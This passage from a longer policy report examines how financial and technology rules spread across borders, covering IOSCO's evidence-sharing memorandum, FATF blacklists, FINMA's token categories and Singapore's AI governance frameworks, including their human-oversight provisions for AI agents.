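Suppose someone buys shares in an American company through a Swiss bank the day before a takeover bid. The trade appears in New York under the bank's name. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American stock markets, suspects that the buyer used confidential information (insider trading). But only the bank knows who the buyer was, and Swiss secrecy law may forbid it to disclose the name.

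Securities regulators dealt with this problem through non-binding agreements to share evidence, and most have now signed the same one. Governments used a harsher method against money laundering, in which criminals disguise their profits as legitimate income. They published lists of countries with weak rules, and banks elsewhere became wary of customers from those countries. In both cases, refusing a voluntary text came to carry significant disadvantages.

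### One agreement at a time

Regulators have good reasons not to help a foreign colleague. *The International Politics of Harmonization* (Simmons, 2001) explains that financial firms press their regulators to keep trading positions confidential. A request for evidence of a crime can also look like an attempt to apply American law abroad, particularly if the suspect traded from a screen in their own country.

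From 1986 the SEC negotiated with foreign regulators one by one. They usually signed a legally non-binding memorandum of understanding, in which each side stated that it intended to share information under certain conditions. By the end of 1997, American regulators had more than 90 such agreements, British regulators had 45 and Japanese regulators had four. Regulators from 49 countries had signed at least one, and 21 of these countries had signed their first with the United States.

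This approach suited the SEC, which could start with the markets it dealt with most. It was less practical for everyone else, because 49 countries would need 1,176 agreements to cover every pair.

Bilateral agreements also work poorly when regulators don't know what to ask for. Barings, a British bank, collapsed in 1995 because of losses run up by one of its traders in Singapore. The exchanges in Singapore and Osaka each had information about part of the bank's position, but no regulator could see all of it. In March 1996, 49 exchanges and clearing houses and 14 regulators agreed to share information about their members' positions. Japan's authorities could not sign because of how Japanese regulation was organised.

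### The multilateral memorandum

In 2002 IOSCO, the international body of securities regulators, introduced a Multilateral Memorandum of Understanding for investigations of fraud and other misconduct. A regulator that signs it can request evidence from every other signatory and agrees to help them in return. This evidence includes trading, bank and brokerage records, and the identities of the people who ultimately own an asset (IOSCO, 2022). Domestic secrecy laws must not block the exchange, so a Swiss signatory would have to be able to give the SEC a buyer's name.

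The memorandum is not legally binding either, but before signing it, a regulator has to satisfy other regulators that its domestic law lets it obtain the evidence and send it abroad. IOSCO listed qualifying regulators in Appendix A. Appendix B listed those that intended to join but still needed legal changes. A-Team Insight's *Six Further Jurisdictions to Join IOSCO's Fight* reports that South Korea and Uruguay moved from Appendix B to Appendix A. Some regulators thus needed a binding domestic law before they could sign the non-binding memorandum, and the listing probably helped them ask their legislatures for one.

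In September 2013, IOSCO increased the pressure on regulators that had not signed the memorandum, arguing that their jurisdictions were potential safe havens for wrongdoers, according to CMS's *IOSCO* (2013). Over the next 12 months, they were to lose their votes, their places on policy committees and the right to nominate candidates for leadership positions, as Markets Media's *Iosco Strengthens Cross-Border Cooperation* reports. Signing is now a condition of full membership. The penalties are fairly mild, since a country's brokers can still do business in New York if its regulator has no vote at IOSCO.

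The memorandum had eight signatories in its first year. The CFTC's undated *List of Signatories to the IOSCO Multilateral Memorandum of Understanding* has 80, including the offshore centres of Bermuda and the British Virgin Islands. There were 129 by October 2022, and IOSCO later reported 131. According to Mondo Visione (2026), Belize joined in 2026, which would bring the total to 132.

Regulators also use the memorandum, and requests under it rose from 56 in 2003 to 5,532 in 2021. Growth in membership explains much of the increase, because eight regulators form only 28 pairs that can exchange requests, while 129 form 8,256. The totals don't show how many requests produced useful evidence. But a regulator that received nothing would presumably stop asking, so the number of requests is a better sign of cooperation than the number of signatures.

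In 2017 IOSCO added an enhanced version of its multilateral MOU. According to SFC's *IOSCO EMMOU*, it also lets regulators share auditors' working papers and telephone and internet records, and compel people to attend interviews. IOSCO wants every signatory of the original to move to it eventually, but progress has been slow. Securities Commission Malaysia's *SC Signs IOSCO's Enhanced Multilateral MOU for Greater Cross-Border Assistance* reports that Malaysia, Kenya and Spain joined 27 existing signatories in 2025. Switzerland, long known for bank secrecy, had already signed.

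### Did cooperation spread insider-trading laws?

Countries whose regulators share evidence may also develop similar laws. Bach and Newman (2010), in *Transgovernmental Networks and Domestic Policy Convergence*, tested this for insider trading with data on 116 countries from 1977 to 2006. They found a statistical relationship, with qualifications, between cooperation among regulators and convergence in national policy.

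The link has several plausible explanations. A regulator may find it hard to investigate insider trading for the SEC if insider trading is legal in its own country. Officials who work on cases together also see each other's laws in use, and those whose laws are weaker can ask for better ones. But a government that has already decided to clean up its stock market is likely to both ban insider trading and join the network, and in that case the network did not cause the ban.

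Another study from the same year, *The international and domestic determinants of insider trading laws* (2010), emphasises competition for investment. Investors prefer markets where insiders can't cheat them, so a country that wants foreign capital has a reason to ban insider trading. The study found that governments were more likely to adopt and enforce these laws when they faced this competition and when their electoral rules made it easier for voters to punish them for a weak economy. Each factor mattered less when the other was strong.

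The two explanations are compatible. Competition can give a finance minister the motive to pass a law, and the network can supply a model and someone to consult about it. Neither explanation requires the SEC to threaten anyone, although access to American investors was a large part of what countries were competing for.

The SEC's influence depended on its institutional capacity as well as the size of the US market. *Even Giants Need a Club* (Bach and Newman, 2005) argues that a large market gives a country influence over international rules only if its institutions have the capacity to use it. Singapore has that capacity but lacks a large market.

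### When a large market has to push

Simmons's 2001 article offers a way to predict when a rule from a dominant financial centre will spread by itself and when the centre will have to press other countries to adopt it. The centre is usually the United States, sometimes together with Britain. Simmons assumes that it writes rules to suit itself and won't drop them even if others object. Whether it needs to apply pressure depends on whether other countries gain by following the rule and whether the centre suffers if they don't.

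| Rule | Do other countries gain by following? | Does the centre suffer if they don't? | How the rule spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank capital | Yes, because weakly regulated banks look risky | A lot | Market pressure, with technical help from an international body |
| Accounting for share offerings | Yes, because their companies want American investors | Little | Market pressure alone |
| Money laundering | No, because secrecy attracts business | A lot | Political pressure through an international body |
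| Sharing evidence of fraud | No, because their firms want confidentiality | Less, and mostly from a few countries | Bilateral agreements |

Companies will adopt foreign accounting rules to gain market access, even when no one threatens them. When Daimler-Benz prepared to list its shares in New York, it had to restate its 1993 results under American rules, which turned a profit of DM615 million into a loss of DM1.8 billion. Other German companies still adopted American or international rules. The SEC did not need to lobby the German government, because the companies wanted the listing.

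Money laundering is different because a country can profit from refusing to follow. If most countries make their banks report suspicious customers, those customers will pay more for an account in a country that doesn't. Simmons quotes a statement of Swiss policy that bank secrecy "at least indirectly concerns substantial economic interests of the state". Bankers in Liechtenstein regarded even mild reporting duties as a threat to their business. Each haven could charge more as the number of havens fell, so early progress against laundering made holding out more profitable.

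Simmons acknowledged that the securities case fits the framework worst. The framework predicted little harmonisation, but dozens of bilateral agreements already existed. Simmons concluded that fraud abroad probably hurt the United States more than the framework had assumed, and suggested that cooperation would become broader and more formal as regulators worried about another collapse like Barings. Cooperation did become more formal a year later, but the 2002 memorandum was mainly for catching fraud, which Simmons had thought bilateral agreements could handle.

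### Fifteen names in 2000

The United States, the largest financial centre, first tried to act alone against money laundering. A 1988 law required the Treasury to negotiate with foreign governments to have their banks record cash deposits of more than $10,000 and provide information in drug investigations. If a bank refused, the president could cut it off from the American clearing system, which processes dollar payments. According to Simmons, the threat had little effect. The Treasury itself opposed it, and officials feared that other countries would retaliate against American banks or that banks would clear their payments elsewhere.

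In 1989 a group of mostly rich countries set up the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), and in 1990 it published its non-binding Forty Recommendations. Under these, governments should make laundering drug money a crime, seize criminals' assets and ban anonymous bank accounts. Teams from other member countries inspect each member, and all the members discuss the results. A member that does badly may get a letter from the FATF's president or, in the worst case, be expelled. Turkey, for several years the only member where money laundering was not a crime, changed its laws under this pressure.

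The FATF could not expel countries that were not members, so it threatened their business instead. In 1996 it publicly attacked a law in the Seychelles that promised immunity from prosecution to anyone who put more than $10 million into approved investments. In June 2000 it published a list of 15 uncooperative jurisdictions, none of them FATF members, and urged financial institutions to be careful in dealing with them. Nine were small islands or island groups, and the others were Israel, Lebanon, Liechtenstein, Panama, the Philippines and Russia.

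The list gave banks a reason to avoid these places even where no law required it. A compliance officer in New York who approved a large transfer from Nauru would have trouble defending the decision if the money turned out to be stolen. Refusing the transfer cost the bank very little, but Nauru could lose most of its financial industry if foreign banks stopped dealing with it. By October 2006 the FATF had removed every country from the list.

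### Why poor countries adopted the rules

The threat of listing doesn't explain every adoption, since many developing countries wrote similar laws without ever appearing on the list. Some had small financial sectors and little reason to think money laundering was among their worst problems. They still had to pay for new investigators, and their banks for new checks.

In *Power and Discourse in Policy Diffusion* (2008), the political scientist Jason Sharman argued that power led governments to adopt anti-money-laundering rules in three ways. Blacklisting coerced some governments directly. Others emulated countries they regarded as respectable. Still others were competing for foreign business and needed to look at least as trustworthy as their neighbours. Evidence that the rules reduced crime played little part.

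Other scholars think governments did learn from experience abroad and chose the policy rationally. Both views can be right, in a sense. A finance minister in a small island state may have learned, correctly, that countries without these laws end up on a list. But the minister would have learned about the punishment for not having the policy, not about whether the policy works, so adopting a useless rule would have been just as rational.

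### How a list becomes a legal duty

The FATF now keeps two lists, which it updates three times a year. Its black list contains Iran, North Korea and Myanmar. The FATF asks governments to take countermeasures against Iran and North Korea, and to apply enhanced checks to business with Myanmar. Its grey list is for countries that have agreed to fix their weaknesses by set deadlines. There were 22 in June, according to FATF's *grey list* (2026). Newsroom America's *FATF Removes Four Countries From Increased Monitoring List* (2026) reports that the FATF removed Bulgaria, Côte d'Ivoire, the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Monaco on 30 October. That left 18 countries on the grey list.

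Neither list is legally binding by itself, but national law can attach duties to it. British law requires banks and other regulated businesses to run enhanced checks on any customer established in a black-listed country. HM Treasury's *Money Laundering Advisory Notice* (2026) refers firms to the FATF's website for the current black list. If the FATF adds a country, British firms acquire a new legal duty without a vote in Parliament. They must also make their branches and subsidiaries in black-listed countries apply equivalent checks.

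Until 30 June 2026, Britain also required firms to apply enhanced checks to grey-listed countries, although the FATF does not ask for these checks and warns against cutting off whole classes of customers. Grey-listing therefore carried a heavier penalty in Britain than the FATF intended. Britain has now removed the automatic duty, but firms must still consider geographic risk, and a cautious bank may well continue to treat grey-listing as a warning.

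Monaco shows what a country may have to do to get off the grey list. After committing to reforms with the FATF in June 2024, it gave its investigating judges and financial intelligence unit more resources, applied its penalties more firmly and seized more suspected criminal property. In June 2026 the FATF decided that Monaco had substantially completed the reforms, but still required a visit to check that they were in use. A country that had reformed only on paper would find it harder to pass such a visit than a comparison of legal texts.

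Monaco had also joined IOSCO's memorandum by 2022, less than two years before the FATF put Monaco on its grey list. The British Virgin Islands belongs to the memorandum and is still on the grey list. A jurisdiction can evidently satisfy IOSCO but not the FATF, because being able to hand over records when another regulator asks is different from finding and prosecuting launderers.

Pressure works less well on governments that lack the means to comply. Haiti has been on the grey list since June 2021 and has missed all its deadlines. The FATF acknowledges the country's social, economic and security problems but still expects it to supervise lawyers and property agents for money-laundering risk. Vietnam may be a different case. Finanssivalvonta's *International cooperation* reports that the FATF expressed "significant concern" about Vietnam's pace in October and will consider further steps if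 the country doesn't improve by the next meeting.

### Is this a fair way to spread rules?

The FATF's members wrote the recommendations and decided which countries had broken them. The countries on the 2000 list had no vote on either, and some members had financial centres that competed with the ones they listed. The recommendations are hard to call voluntary when a country that declines them may lose its foreign banks. The FATF also didn't hold powerful countries to the same standard. In 2016 its assessors rated the United States non-compliant with the recommendation on identifying who really owns companies, but the FATF did not put it on the grey list.

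Defenders of the lists can reply that countries which complied kept their access to foreign banks and investors, which was worth more to them than the business they gave up. A country that sells secrecy to drug traffickers also harms victims of crime abroad, who have no vote there either. And the FATF now lists its own members as well as outsiders. Turkey and South Africa have both spent time on the grey list while members.

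The argument about access is weaker than it looks, because it compares compliance with exclusion, and the large financial centres created that choice. As Simmons points out, smaller centres may adjust to avoid something worse and still wish the dominant centre had never made the rule. A country that was open to foreign banks in 1985, and still is after twenty years of spending on compliance, has spent that money mostly to keep what it already had.

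The argument is stronger for IOSCO's memorandum because it gives members a new benefit. A regulator in Ghana can request brokerage records from one in New York, and vice versa. Members also lose little by admitting a small country, and fraudsters have one fewer place to hide. The case for the money-laundering lists depends on how much crime they prevent, which nobody has measured well.

Singapore and Hong Kong are FATF members, so they have a say in which jurisdictions are listed, but neither could run such a list alone. Singapore could bar AI agents that lack runtime safeguards from its own payment systems, but a global bank can operate without Singapore. Singapore therefore has less leverage over the bank than the FATF had over Nauru, which could not operate without foreign banks.

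SAFR may not need that kind of pressure. A bank gains nothing when its agent sends money to a thief, and customers are unlikely to seek out banks that let this happen, so agent safeguards look more like capital standards than money-laundering rules. But if safeguards proved slow or expensive and banks without them could offer a cheaper service, some countries would have a reason not to require them, and Singapore would need a larger financial centre to pressure those countries on its behalf.

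## Switzerland's categories for digital tokens

In 2017 start-ups began raising large sums by selling digital tokens to the public. A token is an entry in a distributed ledger, a database with copies on many computers, and its owner can usually resell it online. Sellers called these sales initial coin offerings (ICOs), after the initial public offerings in which companies first sell shares to the public. Filecoin, a data storage project, raised $257 million this way in September 2017, according to the Securities and Markets Stakeholder Group, which advises the EU's securities authority.

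Regulators had to decide whether these tokens were securities, like shares and bonds. A company that sells securities to the public usually has to publish a prospectus describing its business and the risks, and firms that trade securities or advise on them need licences. Neither requirement applies to a company that sells vouchers for its own product. Many tokens resembled both securities and vouchers, and buyers had good reason to want protection. The stakeholder group cites an estimate by the research firm Satis Group that 78 percent of the ICOs held in 2017 were scams, though mostly small ones.

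Small jurisdictions faced the problem early because they attracted many of the token issuers. By August 2018, Singaporean issuers had raised $1.3 billion and Swiss issuers $1.1 billion, compared with $330 million for British ones. The figures are from the Cryptoassets Taskforce (2018), a joint body of the British Treasury, the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA).

### Three kinds of token

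On 16 February 2018 the Swiss financial regulator, FINMA, published guidelines for companies planning an initial coin offering (ICO). In them, FINMA explained what information companies should send when asking about a token, and how it would apply existing Swiss law to the token. FINMA sorted tokens by what they do for the holder.

| Category | What the token does | Example | Did FINMA treat it as a security? |
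|---|---|---|---|
| Payment token | Pays for goods or services, with no claim on an issuer | Bitcoin | No, but money-laundering rules applied |
| Utility token | Gives digital access to an application or service | Filecoin | No, if access was its only purpose and buyers could use it when it was issued |
| Asset token | Represents an asset, such as a debt or a share of future earnings | Bankera, a Lithuanian venture that promised a share of its profits | Yes, if it was standardised and suitable for mass trading |

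The examples come from the stakeholder group, not FINMA. A token can belong to more than one category. FINMA called a token a hybrid if it was both a payment token and a utility or asset token, and the rules for both categories applied to it.

Suppose a company in Zurich sells tokens for 10 francs each. Each token will pay for a month of online storage when the company's service opens next year, and until then buyers can trade the tokens freely. Because the token gives access to a service, with no share of profits or right to repayment, it is a utility token rather than an asset token. But FINMA would treat it as a security because buyers can't use it yet. If the company waited until the service was running and sold the tokens purely as storage vouchers, securities law would not apply to them.

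If the company also promotes the token as a way to pay in other online shops, the token becomes a hybrid. The company then has to follow the money-laundering rules as well, and the securities rules still apply if it sells the tokens before the service opens. If the company also gives holders a share of its profits, the token becomes an asset token too, and securities law applies even after the storage service opens.

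The FCA's *Guidance on Cryptoassets* (2019), a consultation paper, describes a similar case in which a firm sells what it calls a "pure utility token", which gives access to an unfinished product and a share of the profits after launch. The FCA would probably treat this as a security despite the name, and FINMA might too. Without the profit share, both regulators would call the Zurich company's token a utility token, but FINMA would treat it as a security before the service opened. It would normally fall outside British securities rules even then, because the FCA's definition of a utility token covers access to a "current or prospective" product.

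### The categories in Europe

The stakeholder group's advice of October 2018 used FINMA's categories throughout and cited the Swiss guidelines in a footnote. It copied the definition of asset tokens word for word, including the phrase "represent assets such as a debt or equity claim on the issuer". It kept the hybrid category and added a label for tokens that carry no rights. Its example of such a token was Tezos, whose legal documents described the $232 million it had raised as donations.

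The group had few other schemes to choose from. In August 2018 it searched the websites of securities authorities in 36 European jurisdictions. Only seven, including Switzerland, had or were developing rules or methods for deciding which ICOs fell under securities law. Fourteen had no clear position. Malta had also acted early, and the group thought its categories were similar to FINMA's apart from the terminology.

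In October 2018 the British Cryptoassets Taskforce also divided tokens into three types, which it called exchange, security and utility tokens. These match FINMA's categories fairly closely, but the Taskforce presented the framework as its own, without crediting FINMA. It defined security tokens by whether they met a definition in British law, whereas FINMA had started from their economic function. The FCA adopted the three types in January 2019, "in line with the Taskforce", and noted that exchange tokens were called "payment tokens" in other frameworks.

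The European Banking Authority (EBA), an EU agency, used payment, investment and utility tokens as categories in its *Report with advice for the European Commission on crypto-assets* (2019). The report never mentions FINMA, but its wording suggests that the categories came through the Taskforce and the stakeholder group. The Taskforce had written that the product or service behind a utility token is "typically provided using a DLT platform", where DLT means distributed ledger technology, and the EBA wrote "often provided using a DLT platform". The EBA added that these tokens are "not accepted as a means of payment for other products or services". The stakeholder group had written almost the same phrase about "other applications".

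The EBA also gives Bankera as its example of an investment token, just as the stakeholder group had for asset tokens. The EBA had renamed the category but still uses "asset token" twice in the same box. The Swiss term probably reached the EBA through the stakeholder group and was not fully edited out.

Britain soon dropped part of its scheme. The Blockchain's *UK Regulator FCA Clarifies Crypto Guidelines with Updated Consultation Paper* (2019) reports that the FCA's final guidance, published in July, merged exchange and utility tokens into a single category of "unregulated tokens". The guidance also created a separate category for e-money tokens, which work like a prepaid balance. The new categories were probably more useful to firms, which mainly wanted to know whether they needed a licence.

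The EU's Markets in Crypto-Assets Regulation, adopted in 2023, moved further from the Swiss scheme. It has separate rules for e-money tokens, which track one official currency, and asset-referenced tokens, which are designed to hold a stable value by tracking something else, such as gold or several currencies. All other tokens it covers, including Bitcoin and utility tokens, form a third group. Asset-referenced tokens are different from FINMA's asset tokens, many of which already count as securities under EU law and so fall outside the regulation.

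The EU regulation uses only one of FINMA's three names, "utility token", and doesn't cite FINMA. One of its exemptions resembles the Swiss approach. A company that sells a utility token for a service already in operation can generally skip the information document that other issuers must publish. FINMA had also been more lenient once a token was usable, but EU officials could easily have thought of the exemption themselves.

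| Document | Tokens used as money | Tokens that are investments | Tokens that give access |
|---|---|---|---|
| FINMA, February 2018 | Payment | Asset | Utility |
| Securities and Markets Stakeholder Group, October 2018 | Payment | Asset | Utility |
| Cryptoassets Taskforce, October 2018 | Exchange | Security | Utility |
| EBA, January 2019 | Payment, exchange or currency | Investment | Utility |
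| FCA consultation, January 2019 | Exchange | Security | Utility |
| FCA final guidance, July 2019 | Unregulated | Security | Unregulated |
| EU regulation, 2023 | No general category | Mostly left to securities law | Utility |

### Did the others copy Switzerland?

The stakeholder group certainly borrowed from FINMA's guidelines. Its advice came eight months later, repeated their text and cited them. The group only advises the EU's securities authority, so this shows that the Swiss categories reached EU policymaking but not that a regulator adopted them. The EBA probably borrowed from FINMA indirectly.

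It is unproven that the British categories came from the Swiss ones. FINMA published first and the structure is similar, but the names and most of the wording differ. The Taskforce had looked at other classifications, because it mentions one that separates "native" from "non-native" tokens. The FCA cites the stakeholder group's report for an estimate of scams, so FCA staff had presumably seen the Swiss categories by January 2019, but the FCA was already using the Taskforce's categories by then.

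A good rival explanation is that regulators elsewhere developed similar categories independently of Switzerland. The FCA reports that most tokens sold in ICOs were marketed as utility tokens, so regulators could have taken that term from the sellers. Financial law already treated payments, investments and prepaid vouchers differently, so an official who asked which existing laws might apply to a token could have arrived at much the same three groups.

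The SEC and MAS both explained how securities law applied to tokens before FINMA did. The SEC applied American law to a token sale in July 2017, and MAS published its guide to digital token offerings that November, three months before FINMA published its own. MAS explained its approach through case studies based on Singapore's statutes. The stakeholder group may have chosen the Swiss scheme because its three short names are much easier to borrow than those case studies.

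### Shared names, different rules

By September 2018 there were 1,930 cryptocurrencies on the market, according to the stakeholder group. An official who had to brief a minister on them could start using FINMA's three category names immediately. Adopting the Basel standards took legislation and trained staff, and a mortgage cap kept some people from buying homes. Borrowing a classification, by contrast, imposed almost no burden, and the official could decide later which rules to apply to each category.

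The categories also left most of the legal analysis to the stakeholder group, which had to divide asset tokens further before it could say which ones EU law covered. It asked whether the holder was owed money or goods, whether the token was transferable, and whether the holder had a say in the project. The group thought securities law applied to a transferable token that paid a share of profits, because it was like a share. It saw no need to regulate a non-transferable token that could only be exchanged for a physical product, because that was more like a prepaid purchase. FINMA classes both as asset tokens. The group warned that any analysis built on the categories was "only as robust as the taxonomy itself".

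Common terms did not produce common rules either. In January 2019 the EBA found that countries were taking different approaches. Belgium had banned the sale of derivatives based on virtual currencies, while Britain was only planning to consult on a ban for ordinary consumers. The EU's 2023 regulation was able to bring in common rules because the EU can make binding law for its members.

SAFR's four outcomes are also a classification. Foreign regulators could adopt the four names quite soon, which would help a bank and its supervisors in several countries compare records. But a regulator could use all four terms without requiring any bank to check a payment before sending it, so the number of countries using SAFR's terms would be a poor measure of how many had its safeguards.

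### The United States kept its own test

American regulators kept the Howey test, which comes from a 1946 Supreme Court case. Davis Wright Tremaine's *SEC Issues Interpretation Applying Federal Securities Laws to Crypto Assets* (2026) explains that, under this test, a deal is an investment contract, and therefore a security, if people invest money in a common enterprise and expect profits from the efforts of others.

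The Howey test covers the whole deal, including what the token does. Buyers of the Zurich company's storage tokens pay money, which the company pools to build its service. If the company encourages them to expect the token's price to rise as it builds the service, the sale probably meets the test and counts as a security. FINMA would also treat the tokens as securities, because buyers couldn't use them yet. Davis Wright Tremaine notes that the Howey test has been difficult to apply to crypto-assets, particularly when buyers resell them.

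The United States has since added its own categories. On 17 March 2026 the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which regulates derivatives, issued a joint interpretation, according to Paul, Weiss' *SEC and CFTC Release Interpretation on Application of Federal Securities Laws*. The interpretation divides crypto-assets into digital commodities, digital collectibles, digital tools, stablecoins and digital securities. Orrick's *SEC Issues Interpretive Guidance on Crypto Asset Classification* (2026) reports that only digital securities are inherently securities.

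A company can still sell a token from one of the other categories as part of an investment contract, so the Howey test still matters. The interpretation also covers when such a contract begins and ends. American regulators sorted tokens partly by function, as FINMA had eight years earlier, but they used none of its three names and kept their own legal test. They had less freedom than FINMA to choose a new approach because the Howey test is binding precedent.

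Until Congress acts, the American categories rest on an interpretation that the two agencies could revise. The CLARITY Act would set rules for the crypto industry in statute, but it suffered a defeat in the Senate on 15 September 2026, according to NPR's *A Trump-backed crypto bill just suffered a bruising defeat in the Senate* (2026). EconoTimes' *Senate Vote Leaves CLARITY Act Pending as Lummis Cites Custody Rules* (2026) gives the vote on a motion to take up the bill as 49 to 50 and describes the bill as still pending on 22 October.

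## Singapore's AI governance frameworks in Southeast Asia and beyond

Outside finance, much of one Singaporean AI framework has already become regional guidance. In February 2024, the digital ministers of the ten countries then in the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) endorsed a guide to AI governance. Its four main parts have the same titles, in the same order, as those of a framework Singapore had published four years earlier, and much of the wording is the same. The guide's effect on the other nine governments, and on companies in their countries, is harder to establish.

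### The framework of 2019 and 2020

Singapore launched the first edition of its Model AI Governance Framework in January 2019 and the second in January 2020, both at the World Economic Forum in Davos, so it evidently wanted foreign readers. The second edition is the *Model Artificial Intelligence Governance Framework* (2020) from the Personal Data Protection Commission (PDPC), a role that the media and technology regulator IMDA fills.

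The framework is voluntary and applies to companies in any industry that use AI on a large scale. It turns existing ethical principles, such as fairness and transparency, into steps a company can carry out, rather than proposing new principles.

One of these steps is deciding how closely people should supervise an AI system. The company estimates how likely a wrong decision is to harm someone and how bad the harm would be, then chooses among three arrangements. With a "human-in-the-loop", the AI only makes recommendations, as when software suggests a diagnosis for a doctor to consider. With a "human-over-the-loop", a person monitors the system and can take control. With a "human-out-of-the-loop", the system acts alone. The ride-hailing company Grab chose the last for assigning drivers to passengers, because it makes more than 5,000 assignments a minute and a poor one rarely hurts anybody.

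Singapore drew on its work in expert groups at the European Commission and the OECD for the second edition of its framework, so other countries' guidance may share the framework's general ideas without having taken them from Singapore.

### What ASEAN kept and what it changed

The *ASEAN Guide on AI Governance and Ethics*, from ASEAN (2024), cites Singapore's second edition and has many sentences in common with it.

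| Part | Singapore, 2020 | ASEAN, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Principles | Two: decisions should be explainable, transparent and fair, and AI should be human-centric | Seven, including security, privacy and accountability |
| Internal governance | Clear roles, risk controls and trained staff | The same, with more about a central ethics board |
| Human involvement | Probability and severity of harm, and three levels of oversight | The same, plus three bands of risk and a warning about staff who approve everything |
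| Operations | Three stages of development, with advice on data and models | Five stages, with much of the same advice, plus energy use |
| Stakeholders | Disclosure, feedback, review of decisions, and six factors for deciding whether to let customers opt out | The same, with five of the six factors, plus help for employees whose jobs change |
| Advice to governments | None | National and regional recommendations |

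The one-sentence descriptions of the four main parts are identical in the two texts. Two of the parts' titles first appeared in Singapore's second edition, which renamed "Customer Relationship Management", for example, as "Stakeholder interaction and communication". Both texts also suggest that a company could explain a refusal by saying "you would have been approved if your average debt was 15% lower". The 15 percent figure is invented, so two groups of officials are unlikely to have chosen it independently.

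ASEAN also consulted UNESCO and European Union documents for its longer list of principles. It added advice on jobs, which Singapore had set aside as a separate subject, and dropped the cost of alternatives from the factors a company should weigh when deciding whether to let customers opt out of AI.

Three of the six organisations in the case studies are Singaporean: a health technology company, the education ministry and the government's digital services group. The others are the Philippine conglomerate Aboitiz, the Indonesian platform Gojek and the accounting firm EY. No other member's government contributed an example.

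ITU's *The ASEAN Guide on AI Governance and Ethics*, a project page on the UN telecommunications agency's website, credits Singapore with leading the guide's development. The page describes a prize-winning contest entry, so it isn't neutral, but the matching text makes the claim easy to believe. The ministers also endorsed the guide at a meeting in Singapore.

### After the ministers endorsed it

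The guide binds neither governments nor companies, but it encourages local authorities to refer to it when they write their own policies. The US-ASEAN Business Council's *ASEAN Releases Regional Guide on AI Governance and Ethics* predicted that the guide's effect would depend on how closely ASEAN members referred to it in their national strategies.

ASEAN (2024) reported in a July business bulletin that six members had national AI policies: Singapore, Vietnam, Thailand, Indonesia, Malaysia and the Philippines. This is weak evidence of the guide's influence, because some of the policies came before it. Singapore's strategy dates from 2019 and Indonesia's from 2020.

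ASEAN's members followed up on two of the guide's regional recommendations. They set up a working group on AI governance, which Singapore leads, according to a press release from the country's digital ministry, *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (MDDI, 2026). In January 2025, ASEAN published a second guide, on generative AI (ASEAN, 2025).

ASEAN's second guide also resembles a Singaporean text, the framework for generative AI published in May 2024. Baker McKenzie describes the guide's nine policy recommendations as generally similar to the framework's. The last two, on safety research and on AI for the public good, have the same titles. Singapore's first framework took four years to reach ASEAN and this one took about eight months, presumably because the members had already accepted one guide that drew on a Singaporean framework.

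Vietnam has since adopted a binding AI law, which its National Assembly passed in December 2025 and which took effect in March 2026. This is consistent with the guide, which does not replace "any existing or upcoming laws". Vietnam's drafters may have taken specific ideas from the guide, but a statute is a different approach from Singapore's voluntary framework.

### Matching AI Verify to larger frameworks

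Singapore has published tables that match its framework to those of the United States and the international standards bodies, which were never likely to adopt a Singaporean text as their own.

IMDA and PDPC launched the AI Verify framework in May 2022 to help companies assess their own AI systems. AI Verify Foundation's *AI Verify Testing Framework* lists 106 checks under 11 principles. For each check, the company records what it did and the evidence for it. One transparency check, for example, is whether the company has a policy on what to tell consumers, and the evidence is the policy document. AI Verify's software can also run technical tests on some systems, such as whether a model treats demographic groups differently. But AI Verify doesn't set a standard that systems must meet or give them a pass or fail, as Future of Privacy Forum's *Explaining the Crosswalk Between Singapore’s AI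 Verify Testing Framework* points out.

The American counterpart is the AI Risk Management Framework, also voluntary, which the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in January 2023. That October, IMDA and NIST published a "crosswalk", a table that matches the two frameworks. The version from NIST (2023) lists 19 American categories with the relevant parts of AI Verify beside each. For the category on third-party risks, for instance, it lists AI Verify's sections on data governance and parts of those on transparency, reproducibility and accountability. A company that has already done this work in Singapore can see where to reuse it in the United States. IMDA says a main aim is to lower costs for industry. MDDI's *Singapore and the US to Deepen Cooperation In AI* calls the crosswalk the first that either government had completed with another government.

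The match is often loose. In 2025 the agencies added a more detailed table for generative AI, which lists one AI Verify accountability check beside 19 American recommendations (NIST, 2025). One procedure is unlikely to satisfy all 19, and the table doesn't show how much of each it covers. The 2023 table omits AI Verify's technical tests because the American framework has nothing equivalent.

NIST's *Crosswalk Documents*, which also lists tables from Microsoft, Korea and Japan, warns that a listing is not an endorsement and does not imply that either document fully covers the other. Singapore's AI Verify Foundation was less careful when it released the 2025 table. It said the table would help companies meet their "AI safety obligations in both countries", although both frameworks are voluntary.

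Singapore has also matched AI Verify to ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for how organisations manage AI. The AI Verify Foundation's *Crosswalk* (2024) covers the standard's list of controls, from writing an AI policy to dealing with suppliers. It doesn't cover the standard's main requirements, such as internal audits and management reviews, so a company could complete every AI Verify check and still not qualify for ISO/IEC 42001 certification.

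A crosswalk, which maps one framework's provisions to another's, can save a company from doing the same paperwork twice. It does not oblige an authority in one country to accept work done under the other's framework. Mutual recognition does impose that obligation for European cyberattack tests. A crosswalk also isn't evidence that Singapore's ideas have spread, because neither side has to change its text. Wael William Diab, who chairs the ISO committee on AI, took the mapping as a sign that more countries are "leveraging ISO/IEC 42001", which is influence from ISO on national frameworks such as Singapore's.

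The tables still have some value for a small jurisdiction. A multinational firm has less reason to object to Singapore's framework if following an American or international one already covers most of the work. Singapore has a better opportunity to change the international standard itself on Diab's committee, in which it takes part, according to MDDI's *Singapore launches worlds first AI testing framework and toolkit to promote transparency*.

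### The framework for AI agents

Singapore returned to Davos on 22 January 2026 to launch IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), which organises its advice into four dimensions. Unlike SAFR, it covers AI agents in any industry. IMDA published an expanded version on 20 May, after feedback from more than 60 companies.

1. **Assess and bound the risks upfront.** Before deploying an agent, a company decides whether the task suits one and limits the tools, data and outside systems it can reach.
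2. **Make humans meaningfully accountable.** The company assigns responsibilities among its own staff and its vendors, and decides which actions need a person's approval.
3. **Implement technical controls and processes.** It builds in safeguards, tests the agent before release and monitors it afterwards.
4. **Enable end-user responsibility.** Users learn what the agent can do, what data it can see and what remains their job. Employees also keep up the skills they would need without it.

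IMDA considers constant human oversight of every agent "impractical at scale" and describes four degrees of involvement. A person can approve every action, approve only significant steps such as any payment, approve only critical ones such as payments above a set amount, or let the agent work alone and audit it later. IMDA says companies should require approval at important checkpoints, particularly for high-stakes or irreversible actions.

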